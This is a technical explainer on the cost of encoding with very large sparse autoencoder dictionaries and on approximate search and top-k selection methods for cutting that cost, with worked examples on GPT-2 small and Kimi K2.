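# Approximate search for encoding with very large sparse dictionaries

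## What a sparse coder's encoder computes and why it is a search problem

A sparse coder, most commonly a sparse autoencoder, is a trained model that describes the internal state of a neural network as a short list of entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, use sparse coders to identify which concepts a language model represents as it processes a text. Safety researchers hope to use the same lists to detect deception and other unwanted behaviour. The largest published dictionaries hold tens of millions of entries, and encoding normally compares every entry with every piece of text, although usually at most a few hundred entries match. Approximate search finds most of the matching entries while skipping most of the comparisons. Search engines for images and documents already use it on large collections of stored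 vectors, and encoding has the same mathematical form as their search problem.

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it produces an activation for each token, which is a vector of d numbers. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, d is 768. Sparse coders often take their activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

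The individual numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning. The usual explanation is that the model represents each property of the input, or feature, as a direction in the d-dimensional space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions for the features present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation may be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

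A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but language models appear to represent many more features than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that they do so by using directions that overlap slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane. Their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. If one feature is active with strength t, the inner products of the activation with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and discarding the negative values recovers the active feature and its strength exactly. If all three features are active with equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as when none is active. Overlapping storage works as long as few features are active at once.

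Superposition is still a hypothesis about real models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found the hypothesis useful in practice but thought it had not been tested much.

### The encoder and the decoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, then a list of those directions, with a strength for each, should be a more readable description than the raw numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of n candidate directions, with n much larger than d, and describes each activation with a few of them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, use this form:

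z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

x is the activation and b_pre is a learned offset, which starts training near the centre of the data. The matrix W_enc has n rows of d numbers, one row for each dictionary entry. Multiplying it by x − b_pre gives n scores, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that entry's column of W_dec, sums the results and adds b_pre. Training adjusts all these parameters to make the reconstruction x̂ close to x. Because only k entries can contribute to any one token, training favours directions that are useful for many tokens.

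The dictionary's entries are called latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reserve the word "feature" for the human-interpretable concept that a latent may capture, because a latent can instead represent a mixture of several concepts or nothing recognisable. Older papers, including one by Templeton and colleagues, use "feature" for both the latent and the concept.

A transcoder has an encoder of the same form as an autoencoder's, but its decoder is trained to predict the output of one of the model's sublayers rather than reconstruct the input activation. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds for Google's open Gemma 3 models. The search problem is the same for both because it involves only the encoder.

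In a sparse autoencoder, the score of a latent depends on its own encoder row and the activation, but not on any other latent. Some older sparse coding methods instead solve an optimisation problem for each input, in which the right strength for one entry depends on which others are in use. The latents in a sparse autoencoder interact only when TopK compares their scores, so it is possible in principle to find the highest-scoring latents without computing scores for the others.

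### A dictionary of six latents

As an example, suppose d = 3, n = 6 and k = 2, with offset b_pre = (3, 0, 0) and activation x = (4.2, 1.6, 3). For simplicity, suppose also that each latent's decoder vector equals its encoder row. In real coders, the two are roughly equal at the start of training and then diverge.

The score of latent i is w_i · (x − b_pre), where w_i is its encoder row. This equals w_i · x + b_i, where b_i = −w_i · b_pre is the latent's constant bias.

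| Latent | Encoder row w_i | w_i · x | Bias b_i | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 4.2 | −3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3.8 | −1.8 | 2 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | 1.44 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 6 | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −1.56 | 2.4 | 0.84 |

TopK keeps latents 3 and 4, with scores of 3 and 2. The decoder computes 3 × (0, 0, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (3, 0, 0), which is (4.2, 1.6, 3), the activation exactly. Latents 1 and 2 have fairly high scores only because their rows overlap with the row of latent 4. This overlap causes interference, which is a result of superposition, and here the selection step removes it. Reconstructions from real dictionaries are less exact. Those of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, and the remainder was error.

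### Encoding as maximum inner product search

The bias looks like a complication, since a vector search engine compares vectors and has no place for a separate constant. The remedy is to make the constant part of the vector. Append b_i to the encoder row, append the number 1 to the activation, and the score becomes a single inner product:

w_i · x + b_i = (w_i, b_i) · (x, 1)

For latent 4 this gives (0.6, 0.8, 0, −1.8) · (4.2, 1.6, 3, 1) = 2, as in the table. Many coders also learn a separate encoder bias for each latent, which is added to b_i. McDougall and colleagues already do the first half of this work by folding the offset into the encoder's parameters after training, so it doesn't have to be subtracted later.

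Encoding a token with a TopK coder therefore means finding the k stored vectors that have the largest inner products with a query vector, a problem called maximum inner product search (MIPS). The stored vectors are the n extended encoder rows, which are fixed after training, and the query is the token's extended activation. A June 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread notes that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Exact encoding is a brute-force search that computes all n scores for each token and keeps the k largest. A search index is a data structure, built once over the stored vectors, that is designed to avoid most of that work.

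Dropping the bias and searching with w_i · x alone would wrongly return latents 1 and 4 in the toy example, because the offset inflates the score of every row that points along the first axis. Searching by distance also returns the wrong latents. The squared distance between a query q and a stored vector v is |q|² + |v|² − 2 q · v, so distance and inner product give the same ranking only if all the stored vectors have the same length. The six extended rows differ in length, and the two nearest to the query are latents 3 and 2, while latent 4, which belongs in the answer, comes fourth. In this example, subtracting b_pre from the activation first would fix both problems, since the plain rows all have length 1. The rows of a trained encoder are not guaranteed to have equal lengths, because the usual training recipes constrain the lengths of the decoder vectors but not those of the encoder rows.

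### Fixed counts and cutoffs

TopK is one of several rules for deciding which latents are active. The main alternative is a threshold. JumpReLU, which McDougall and colleagues chose, gives each latent its own learned cutoff θ_i. A latent keeps its score if it exceeds the cutoff and is otherwise set to zero. The sparse autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues used the simpler ReLU rule, which adds a bias to each score and uses a cutoff of zero.

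BatchTopK also belongs with the threshold rules, despite its name. During training, it keeps the b × k highest scores across a batch of b tokens, so one token may use more latents than another. After training, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe, a single global cutoff replaces this selection. Gao and colleagues point out that TopK without an encoder bias is also equivalent to a threshold rule, a JumpReLU whose threshold is set for each token so that exactly k latents clear it. However, that threshold is unknown until the search is done, so the search cannot use it.

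The two kinds of rule require different searches, because TopK always returns k latents, while the number that pass a cutoff depends on the activation. For the activation in the table, a cutoff of 1.5 returns three latents (2, 3 and 4), whereas TopK with k = 2 returns two. For a second activation, (3.5, 0, 0), the highest score is 0.5, so the same cutoff returns no latents, but TopK still returns latents 1 and 4.

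The extra coordinate can also include the threshold. The condition w_i · x + b_i > θ_i is the same as (w_i, b_i − θ_i) · (x, 1) > 0, so the search must return every stored vector whose inner product with the query is positive. Most of the difficulty is in returning all of them. If a search engine can return only a fixed number of results, that number must be large enough for the tokens that activate the most latents. If it fetches 100 candidates for a token on which 140 latents exceed their thresholds, it misses at least 40, however good the search is. The number of active latents per token, called L0 when averaged over tokens, varies considerably between coders. The Gemma Scope 2 coders target L0 values from 10 to 150, and the three dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues averaged fewer than 300.

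TopK and JumpReLU are both still in use, so a search method for sparse coders has to handle both. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction among the rules they compared, though they conceded that forcing exactly k latents on every token is probably not ideal. McDougall and colleagues preferred JumpReLU, which they considered a slight improvement on the alternatives.

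### Recall, density and dead latents

The recall of an approximate search on one token is the fraction of the truly highest-scoring latents that it returns. Recall is usually reported as an average over many tokens. The search without a bias found latent 4 but missed latent 3, so its recall on that token was one half. Under a threshold rule, recall is the fraction of the latents above their cutoffs that the search returns, however many there are.

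The density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. Under TopK, the densities of all the latents add up to k, so a larger dictionary with the same k has a lower average density. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, out of about 12 million that were ever active, so their average density was below one token in 40,000. Densities vary widely. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of density roughly follows a bell curve, so the typical latent's density is well below the mean. The two densest latents that recurred across their GPT-2 small dictionaries were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens, and both seemed to track little more than position in the text.

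A dead latent is one that never activates. In practice, latents are counted as dead if they don't activate in a finite sample, which was ten million tokens for both groups. This can misclassify rare latents. If activations were independent, a latent with a density of one in ten million would have a 37% chance of not activating in such a sample, and so of being counted as dead despite responding to something real. A search can leave out truly dead latents because they contribute nothing to an encoding.

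### How dictionaries grew to millions of latents

Nobody knows how many features a large language model has, and the main evidence that small dictionaries miss many of them comes from Templeton and colleagues. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but only about 60% of them had a corresponding latent in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. If that relation continues to hold for rarer concepts, one that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features.

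Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and that most of their measures of latent quality improved as dictionaries grew.

Some of that growth comes from dividing the same concepts more finely. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Shi and colleagues warn against treating a dictionary's width as a count of features. Wider dictionaries are also not always better. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that on the outputs of attention layers, dictionaries of 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than dictionaries of 16,000 at the same sparsity, and they suspect excessive splitting is the cause. Very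 large dictionaries are most useful for studying rare and specific concepts, which are often the focus of safety work.

The largest dictionaries on record date from 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, of which 2%, 35% and 65% were dead. Gao and colleagues trained 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% were dead because they used a different initialisation and an extra loss term that gives dead latents a training signal. That left about 15 million live latents, compared with about 12 million in the 34-million-latent dictionary.

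Later releases have mostly favored coverage over width. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) includes dictionaries of 16,000 and 256,000 latents for every layer, but its largest, with about 1 million, are available only for selected layers. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) describes a sparse autoencoder trained on 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, but does not give the dictionary size. The largest examples Shi and colleagues (2026) used to illustrate the scale of the field were still the dictionaries of 16 and 34 million latents.

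The "millions" in the title of the paper by He and colleagues refers to the total number of latents across many dictionaries, none larger than 65,000. For the smallest of three Qwen3 models, their coders cover three sites in each of 28 layers, and 84 dictionaries of 65,000 latents total about 5.5 million. Searching these differs from searching one dictionary of 5.5 million latents because each token requires 84 separate searches, each over a collection small enough that brute force may be hard to improve on.

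## Working out what exact encoding costs

Each of the n inner products in exact encoding takes d multiplications and almost as many additions, so encoding a token requires about 2·n·d operations. The encoder's n·d weights occupy 2·n·d bytes at the usual 16 bits per weight. Both numbers are the same whether a token activates ten latents or three hundred.

The steps after scoring need far less arithmetic. Selection takes a few comparisons per score, and decoding takes about 2kd operations. In the example with six latents, scoring takes 36 operations and decoding takes 12. With 16 million latents and k = 64, scoring takes about 260,000 times as many operations as decoding. Someone who already knows which latents matter can score only those, with a small fraction of the operations.

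### Why the encoder's forward pass dominates

The best evidence on how computing time is divided comes from training, where the encoder's forward pass is one of six large computations. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) lists the others as the decoder's forward pass and the gradients for the encoder weights, the decoder weights, the latents and the offset b_pre. With dense matrix multiplication, each of the six takes about 2*nd* operations per token, for a total of 12*nd*, which matches the paper's total for a TopK coder.

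Gao and colleagues wrote GPU programs, called kernels, that avoid most of this work by exploiting the zeros that TopK leaves behind:

- The decoder's forward pass needs only the k columns of the active latents, and only those columns receive a gradient from that token.
- The gradient for the latents matters only at the k active positions, so a second kernel computes the product of two dense matrices at those positions and nowhere else.
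- The encoder's gradient affects only k rows.
- All tokens share the offset b_pre, so its gradient needs one multiplication by the encoder weights per batch, after summing over the tokens, instead of one per token.

The encoder's forward pass is the only dense step left. It accounts for 2·n·d of the original 12·n·d operations, so the saving approaches a factor of six as the other steps become negligible. The same trick cannot shrink the forward pass, because all the scores must be computed to find which k latents are active.

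Gao and colleagues found that the forward pass took up much of the computation in practice. The extra loss term they used to revive dead latents supports this finding. It requires a second decoding step but reuses the scores, and it added only about 10% to the computation used in training.

The scores also took up much of the memory. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens in most of their experiments, because large batches make it easier to spread the work over many GPUs. With 16 million latents, the scores for one such batch take up 4.4 terabytes at 16 bits each, and TopK discards nearly all of them. They split their 16-million-latent coder 512 ways, which would reduce each share of the scores to 8.6 gigabytes. The GPUs then had to exchange lists of their best candidates to find the overall top k. At the largest sizes, a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs.

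Encoding with a finished dictionary is simpler than training one. It needs no gradients and can use smaller batches, so the scores don't have to take up terabytes. However, the sparse kernels barely speed up encoding, because the one step they leave dense accounts for nearly all of the computation.

### A worked example on a trillion-parameter model

Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking includes a measured speed to compare with the compute needed for exact encoding. To collect the 3 billion activations for its sparse autoencoder, Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running language models efficiently. Goodfire ran the model on prepared text, and the modified program copied the residual stream at one layer. Waiting for each copy to reach the disk would have stalled the model, so the GPU put activations in a spare buffer in its own memory and kept running the model. Separate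 CPU threads then moved the activations to main memory, compressed them and wrote them to disk.

This arrangement processed 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs, or 1,750 per GPU. At that rate, ten machines finish the job in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would have needed close to a week on the same hardware.

Goodfire stored the activations first and trained its coder afterwards. Suppose instead that a finished encoder ran on the same eight GPUs and encoded each activation as it appeared. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the model's width as 7,168. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32.6 billion of them for each token, because it sends each token to 8 of its 384 expert subnetworks. Kimi K2 Thinking has the same architecture. A forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter, or 65 billion per token, plus some work in the attention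 layers that grows with the length of the text.

| | 1 million latents | 16 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 15 billion | 240 billion |
| Compared with the model's forward pass | 0.23 times | 3.7 times |
| Operations per second per GPU | 26 trillion | 420 trillion |
| Share of a GPU's realistic speed | 3% | about half |
| Encoder weights at 16 bits | 15 GB | 240 GB |

The table takes a million as 2^20 and assumes that the GPUs were H200s, since Goodfire does not name the type. NVIDIA lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that speed requires matrices in which half the entries are zero in a fixed pattern. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists 989 trillion for ordinary matrices. According to *All About Rooflines* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, real programs usually reach 80–85% of the peak on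 the H100, which has the same peak arithmetic speed. A realistic figure for the H200 is therefore about 800 trillion.

The larger encoder does not fit on one H200, which has 141 GB of memory. Split across eight H200s, it takes 30 GB on each, on top of the model's weights.

The larger encoder, with 16 million latents, needs almost four times as many operations as the model it is meant to explain, but the time it adds looks much smaller than that ratio suggests. At 1,750 tokens per second, each GPU performs about 114 trillion operations per second for the model, only 14% of its realistic speed. The rest of the time probably goes to communication between GPUs, the small and uneven matrix multiplications in the experts, and harvesting. An encoder is a single large matrix multiplication, which GPUs handle very efficiently. If it ran at full realistic speed and did not overlap with the model's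 work, the 16-million-latent encoder would reduce throughput from 14,000 to about 9,200 tokens per second, and the one-million-latent encoder would reduce it to about 13,600.

Processing all 3 billion tokens would take about 480 GPU-hours for the model, 250 for the larger encoder and 16 for the smaller one. These estimates leave out the selection step, which reads every score again. They also depend on how efficiently the model runs, and a faster model server would make the encoder's share larger. Newer GPUs should change the balance less, because they speed up both parts. NVIDIA's B200 performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*. At Goodfire's token rate, the larger encoder would use less than a quarter of the speed the B200 can realistically reach, but the model would also process more tokens on that GPU.

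### Large batches and single tokens

The estimates above assume that arithmetic limits encoding speed, which is true only when the GPU encodes many tokens at once. The GPU has to move the encoder's weights from its main memory to its arithmetic units before using them. Each weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token, so a batch of B tokens involves about B operations per byte read.

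Austin and colleagues compare this ratio with what the hardware can sustain. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations for each byte it reads. Memory bandwidth limits the speed in batches of fewer than about 300 tokens, because weights arrive more slowly than the arithmetic units can use them, and arithmetic limits it in larger batches. The H200 has faster memory, at 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so its threshold is about 206.

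These thresholds do not include reading activations or writing scores. Including both changes the ratio for a very large dictionary from B to Bd/(B + d). This makes little difference at a width of 7,168, but at GPT-2 small's width of 768 it raises the H100's threshold from about 300 tokens to 480.

A language model reading existing text processes thousands of tokens together, so arithmetic limits an encoder running alongside it. This applies to Goodfire's harvest and to any audit of saved transcripts. When a model writes text, it produces one token at a time in each conversation, so memory bandwidth limits both the model and the encoder if few conversations are in progress.

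For a single conversation, the one-million-latent encoder has to read 15 GB of weights for every token. Google Cloud's *Kimi K2 Thinking* page notes that the model can run with 4-bit weights, in which case its 32.6 billion active parameters take up at least 16 GB. The encoder would therefore nearly double the model's memory traffic, while adding 23% to its arithmetic. The 16-million-latent encoder reads about 15 times as much as the model. Spread over eight H200s, the smaller encoder needs at least 0.4 milliseconds per token and the larger one at least 6.3 milliseconds.

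Serving many conversations at once reduces memory traffic per conversation more for the encoder than for the model. With 64 conversations, the encoder still reads its weights only once per step, but the model reads more weights than it would for one conversation because different tokens use different experts. If the expert choices were independent and evenly spread, 64 tokens would use about three quarters of the experts, and the model would read roughly 380 GB. The smaller encoder would then add about 4% to the memory traffic and the larger one about 60%.

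A monitor can also avoid the problem by collecting activations as the model generates text and encoding them together. The activations of 300 tokens take up only about 4 MB. This delays the results for each token, which is acceptable for logging but not for a monitor that has to intervene before the next token.

Batch size also determines how much time an approximate search can save. Suppose an index lets each token skip 99% of the dictionary. For a single token, the GPU reads 1% of the weights, and encoding could be up to 100 times faster. In a batch of 300 tokens that each need an unrelated 1%, the tokens together need about 95% of the weights. The GPU does a hundredth of the arithmetic but reads nearly as many weights as in exact encoding, so it saves little time. To save a comparable amount of time on large batches, the search has to gather tens of thousands of tokens and process together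 those that need the same weights.

### Encoding several layers

If each layer has its own dictionary, the total computation grows with the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries of two widths, 16,000 and 256,000 latents, for every layer of Gemma 3. Across the 61 layers of Kimi K2, those widths would give totals of about 1 million and 16 million latents. Encoding would then take nearly the same amount of arithmetic as for the two encoders in the table, 22% of the model's forward pass and 3.5 times the forward pass respectively. Encoding the attention outputs and the outputs of the feedforward (MLP) sublayers, as well as the residual stream, would roughly triple both figures if all three had dictionaries of the same width.

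In coders that reconstruct several layers at once, the decoder also takes a lot of compute. In the designs of McDougall and colleagues, a latent reads from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one, so with dense arithmetic the number of operations grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced this to roughly linear growth with a variant of Gao's sparse kernels, and the encoder again takes the largest share of the compute.

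### Storing activations or sparse codes

A team that expects to search the same text repeatedly can encode it once and keep the result. Goodfire's 3 billion activations took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11,000 bytes per token. Without compression, each token's 7,168 16-bit numbers would take 14,336 bytes.

A sparse code stores only the position and strength of each active latent. Three bytes are enough to number 16 million latents, and two more can hold the strength. At the L0 values of 10 to 150 that McDougall and colleagues targeted, each token takes 50 to 750 bytes. Three billion tokens then take 0.15 to 2.25 TB, which is 15 to 220 times smaller than Goodfire's compressed activations. Storing every score of a 16-million-latent dictionary would take about 100,000 TB.

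The savings are even larger for projects that cover many layers. At Goodfire's compressed size, activations from all 61 layers of Kimi K2 Thinking would take about 2,000 TB for the same text. Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations for *Gemma Scope* (2024) and stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2.

However, sparse codes cannot fully replace the activations. They leave out whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and nobody can use them to train a better dictionary on the original data. Also, if an approximate encoder misses a latent and the activation was not saved, the only way to find the latent is to run the language model on the text again.

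### When the encoder is the bottleneck

The encoder and the model's forward pass need the same number of operations when n equals the number of active parameters divided by d. For Kimi K2, that is about 4.5 million latents. The newer *Kimi K3* has the same width but uses 104 billion parameters per token, so the operation counts are equal at about 14.5 million latents. A dictionary that accounts for most of the computation in studying one model can therefore add relatively little for a larger one.

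The break-even point also depends on the workload. The table below gives estimates for Kimi K2 Thinking, again assuming H200s and a 16-bit encoder.

| Workload | Encoder adds 10% | Encoder costs as much as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text, one layer, counted in operations | 450,000 latents | 4.5 million |
| Reading text, one layer, counted in time at Goodfire's speed | 3.2 million | 32 million |
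| Reading text, all 61 layers, counted in operations | 7,500 per layer | 75,000 per layer |
| Writing text, one conversation, counted in bytes read | 110,000 | 1.1 million |
| Writing text, 64 conversations, counted in bytes read | 2.7 million | 27 million |

Approximate search would save little time for a team that reads text at Goodfire's speed and encodes one layer with a million latents. Even if encoding took no time, the whole job would finish only about 3% sooner. With 16 million latents, eliminating encoding time would save about a third of the total. The saving would be about the same with dictionaries of 256,000 latents at every layer, but it would be spread over 61 separate searches.

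If the activations are already on disk, the model's forward pass doesn't have to be run again, and speed depends only on the encoder and the disk. With 16,000 latents, a single H200 could encode about 3.4 million tokens per second, but the disk would have to deliver 37 GB per second to keep up, so the disk is likely to be the bottleneck. With a million latents, the GPU encodes about 53,000 tokens per second and needs only 0.6 GB per second from the disk. With 16 million latents, spread over enough GPUs to hold the weights, throughput is about 3,300 tokens per second per GPU, and encoding takes nearly all of the time.

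## Scoring every latent more cheaply

An encoder can save time while still scoring every latent, so none is excluded from selection. It can find the highest scores faster, keep the scores out of the GPU's main memory, or compute them with fewer bits.

A full scan can run faster than an index that computes fewer inner products. *To Index or Not to Index* (Abuzaid, Sethi and colleagues, 2017) compared plain matrix multiplication with two indexes that find the largest inner products exactly while skipping many of the stored vectors. Matrix multiplication was 1.9 to 3.1 times as fast as the indexes on recommendation data from Netflix, but the indexes were 2 to 3.5 times as fast on data from Yahoo. Matrix multiplication libraries use the hardware so well that they ran about 40 times as fast as code that computed the same inner products one at a time.

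### Approximate top-k selection

Selecting the top k scores takes few operations, but they are comparisons, which run on a chip's much slower vector units. More than 95% of the arithmetic capacity of a TPU, Google's machine-learning chip, is in units that only multiply matrices, and GPUs have a similar split. Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025) timed a standard exact routine that picked the top 2% of the hidden activations in Google's Gemma 2 9B, in *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K*. On a TPU v5e, the routine took 27 times as long as the matrix product that generated the activations. On an NVIDIA A100, it took 4.8 times as long.

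Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*, greatly reduced the computation needed for selection by allowing some errors. Their method, which Google's JAX library offers as approx_max_k, splits the n scores into L buckets, keeps only the highest score in each, then sorts those L scores and returns the top k. It misses a top-k latent only when a higher-scoring latent is in the same bucket.

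Suppose that each latent is equally likely to be in any bucket. The latent of rank r has r − 1 latents above it, and each of them is in a different bucket with probability 1 − 1/L. The latent therefore survives with probability

(1 − 1/L)^(r−1)

and the average over the top k ranks is

recall = (L/k) × (1 − (1 − 1/L)^k)

For k = 64 and L = 4,096, average recall is about 0.992. The search always keeps the highest-scoring latent but keeps the 64th with probability 0.985, so it loses weak activations most often. It still returns 64 latents, so about once every two tokens it replaces a latent that exact encoding would have kept with one that exact encoding would have left out.

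Chern and colleagues gave a lower figure for average recall, (1 − 1/L)^(k−1), because they counted every latent in a shared bucket as lost, including the highest. Key, Ribar and colleagues (2024) pointed out the mistake in *Approximate Top-k for Increased Parallelism* and derived the average above. The lower figure is the probability that the kth latent survives, so a recall target based on it applies to the weakest active latent, and average recall is higher. With k = 64 and the default target of 0.95 in approx_max_k, the formula of Chern and colleagues gives about 1,230 buckets, for an average recall of 0.975.

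Samaga and colleagues generalized the method to keep the K′ highest scores in each bucket. A latent then drops out only if at least K′ higher-scoring latents share its bucket. This change makes a large difference for a sparse coder, even with the number of survivors to sort held at 4,096. The figures below are for k = 64 and again assume random placement.

| Kept per bucket (K′) | Buckets | Chance of losing the 64th latent | Tokens per lost latent |
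|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 1.5% | 2 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 0.05% | 100 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 0.00005% | 150,000 |

Keeping more scores per bucket also saves time when k is large, because fewer survivors need sorting. On a TPU v5e, the JAX function took 305 microseconds to find the top 1,024 of 262,144 values with at least 99% recall, while the new version with K′ = 4 took 27 microseconds.

Random placement is a strong assumption. Key and colleagues simulated data in which neighbouring values were correlated, and recall fell sharply when each bucket held a contiguous block. It recovered when they assigned values to the buckets in turn or shuffled them first. A dictionary's latents are in no particular order after ordinary training, but someone may have sorted them by topic or density. Shuffling the encoder rows once before encoding starts removes that problem without adding computation during encoding.

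Shuffling cannot help a latent that always fires alongside the same stronger one. The buckets stay fixed from token to token, so if the two latents share a bucket and K′ = 1, the weaker one is never selected. In a dictionary of 16 million latents with 4,096 buckets, if every latent had one such companion, about 4,096 latents would never be selected, though average recall would hardly change. With K′ = 4, a latent is missed only when four stronger ones are active in its bucket, which is a good reason to prefer K′ = 4 even where K′ = 1 is slightly faster.

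On GPUs, approximate selection may not be worth using. In the test most similar to sparse coding, Key and colleagues ranked 2.65 million entries in a biomedical database and kept the top 100. Their bucketed method ran two to four times as fast as PyTorch's exact routine, with good recall. But in their speed tests, the exact routines in another library, RAFT, were particularly fast when the list was long and k was small, as in encoding with a very large sparse dictionary.

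Approximate selection also does not speed up the matrix product. Samaga and colleagues searched a million 128-dimensional vectors for 1,024 queries, and the product took 7 milliseconds while exact selection took 587. At Kimi K2's width of 7,168, the product for the same search would take at least 78 milliseconds at the TPU's peak speed. Selecting with K′ = 4 cuts the final sort to 3.5 milliseconds, so the product would take about 95% of the total time if the first stage added none.

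### Selecting across several GPUs

When several GPUs share a dictionary, each one finds the best latents in its own part, called a shard, before they exchange candidates. During training, Gao and colleagues limited this exchange with a capacity factor of 2, so each shard could send at most twice its expected share.

With k = 64 and eight shards, the expected share is 8 latents per shard for each token, and the cap is 16. If the active latents are spread at random, some shard exceeds its cap on about 1.4% of tokens, and the search loses about one latent every 45 tokens, which gives a recall of 0.9997.

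The cap does more damage when related latents are on the same shard. Suppose an engineer has sorted the dictionary by topic, and a token about San Francisco activates 30 latents on one shard. The shard sends its top 16 and drops the other 14, even if all 14 score higher than most of the candidates from other shards. The encoding then loses detail about the text's main subject and gains weak latents from other shards. Training from random starting weights doesn't systematically group related latents on the same shard, so this is mainly a risk for dictionaries that someone has reordered.

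It can also happen when shards follow the structure of the model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder on all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. The transcoder selects the top 360 latents across all layers, an average of 10 per layer, but layer 16 averaged 14.4 active latents and the last layer only 0.9. If each layer had its own shard with a cap of 20, the middle layers would have little room for tokens that activate more latents than usual.

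With 512 shards, the number Gao and colleagues used for their largest coder, twice the expected share of 64 latents is only a quarter of a latent per token. A cap of that size has to be rounded up to one or applied to a whole batch:

- With a cap of one latent per token, each shard acts as a bucket with K′ = 1. The formula for L = 512 gives an average recall of 0.94, and 0.88 for the 64th latent.
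- With a cap on the whole batch, one dense latent can use up a shard's allowance. The densest latent in GPT-2 small was active on about 40% of tokens, which would exceed a cap of 25% by itself.

If every shard sends its own top k, the combined list always contains the overall top k, because any latent in the overall top k is also in the top k on its own shard. With eight shards and k = 64, the shards exchange 512 candidates per token, or about 3 KB at six bytes each, which is less than the 14 KB activation. With 512 shards, they exchange about 200 KB per token. A cap is therefore understandable in training at that scale, but an encoder on eight GPUs doesn't need one.

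### Keeping the scores out of memory

In a simple implementation, one GPU program multiplies the matrices and writes all the scores to main memory, and another reads them back to select the highest. A fused program does both. It compares each score with the current best in its bucket as soon as it computes the score, so it never writes the full set to main memory.

On a TPU v4, with 1,024 queries and about a million vectors of 128 dimensions, the fused program of Chern and colleagues took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 24.9 milliseconds for a version of the same bucket method built from standard operations. In a similar test by Samaga and colleagues, fusing the first stage reduced the total time from 22 milliseconds to 10.

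Fusion adds no time as long as the vector units keep up with the matrix units. Updating a bucket's list takes 5K′ − 2 vector operations per score, which is 3 for K′ = 1 and 18 for K′ = 4. According to Chern and colleagues, when the vectors have 128 dimensions, the vector units can keep up only if they do no more than about 4 operations per score on a TPU v4 and 16 on an A100. This limit grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, because the matrix units take longer to compute each score. At 7,168 dimensions, it is about 225 operations on the TPU v4 and 900 on the A100, so the 18 operations for K′ = 4 are well within it.

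A coder with fixed cutoffs, such as JumpReLU, suits fusion even better because one comparison per score decides whether a latent is active. The result is exact, though the program has to handle lists of active latents that vary in length from token to token.

The most detailed recent measurements come from a different application, described in *A Feature-Major Codebook for Memory-Efficient Sparse-Binary Self-Organizing Maps* (Amos, 2026). Amos built a map of 29.9 million medical articles by repeatedly using exact search to match each article to the nearest of a set of stored vectors. With 65,536 vectors, an unfused version spent 15.4 seconds computing and writing scores and 47.3 seconds reading them back to find the best matches. The second step took three quarters of the time but accounted for about a quarter of the memory traffic.

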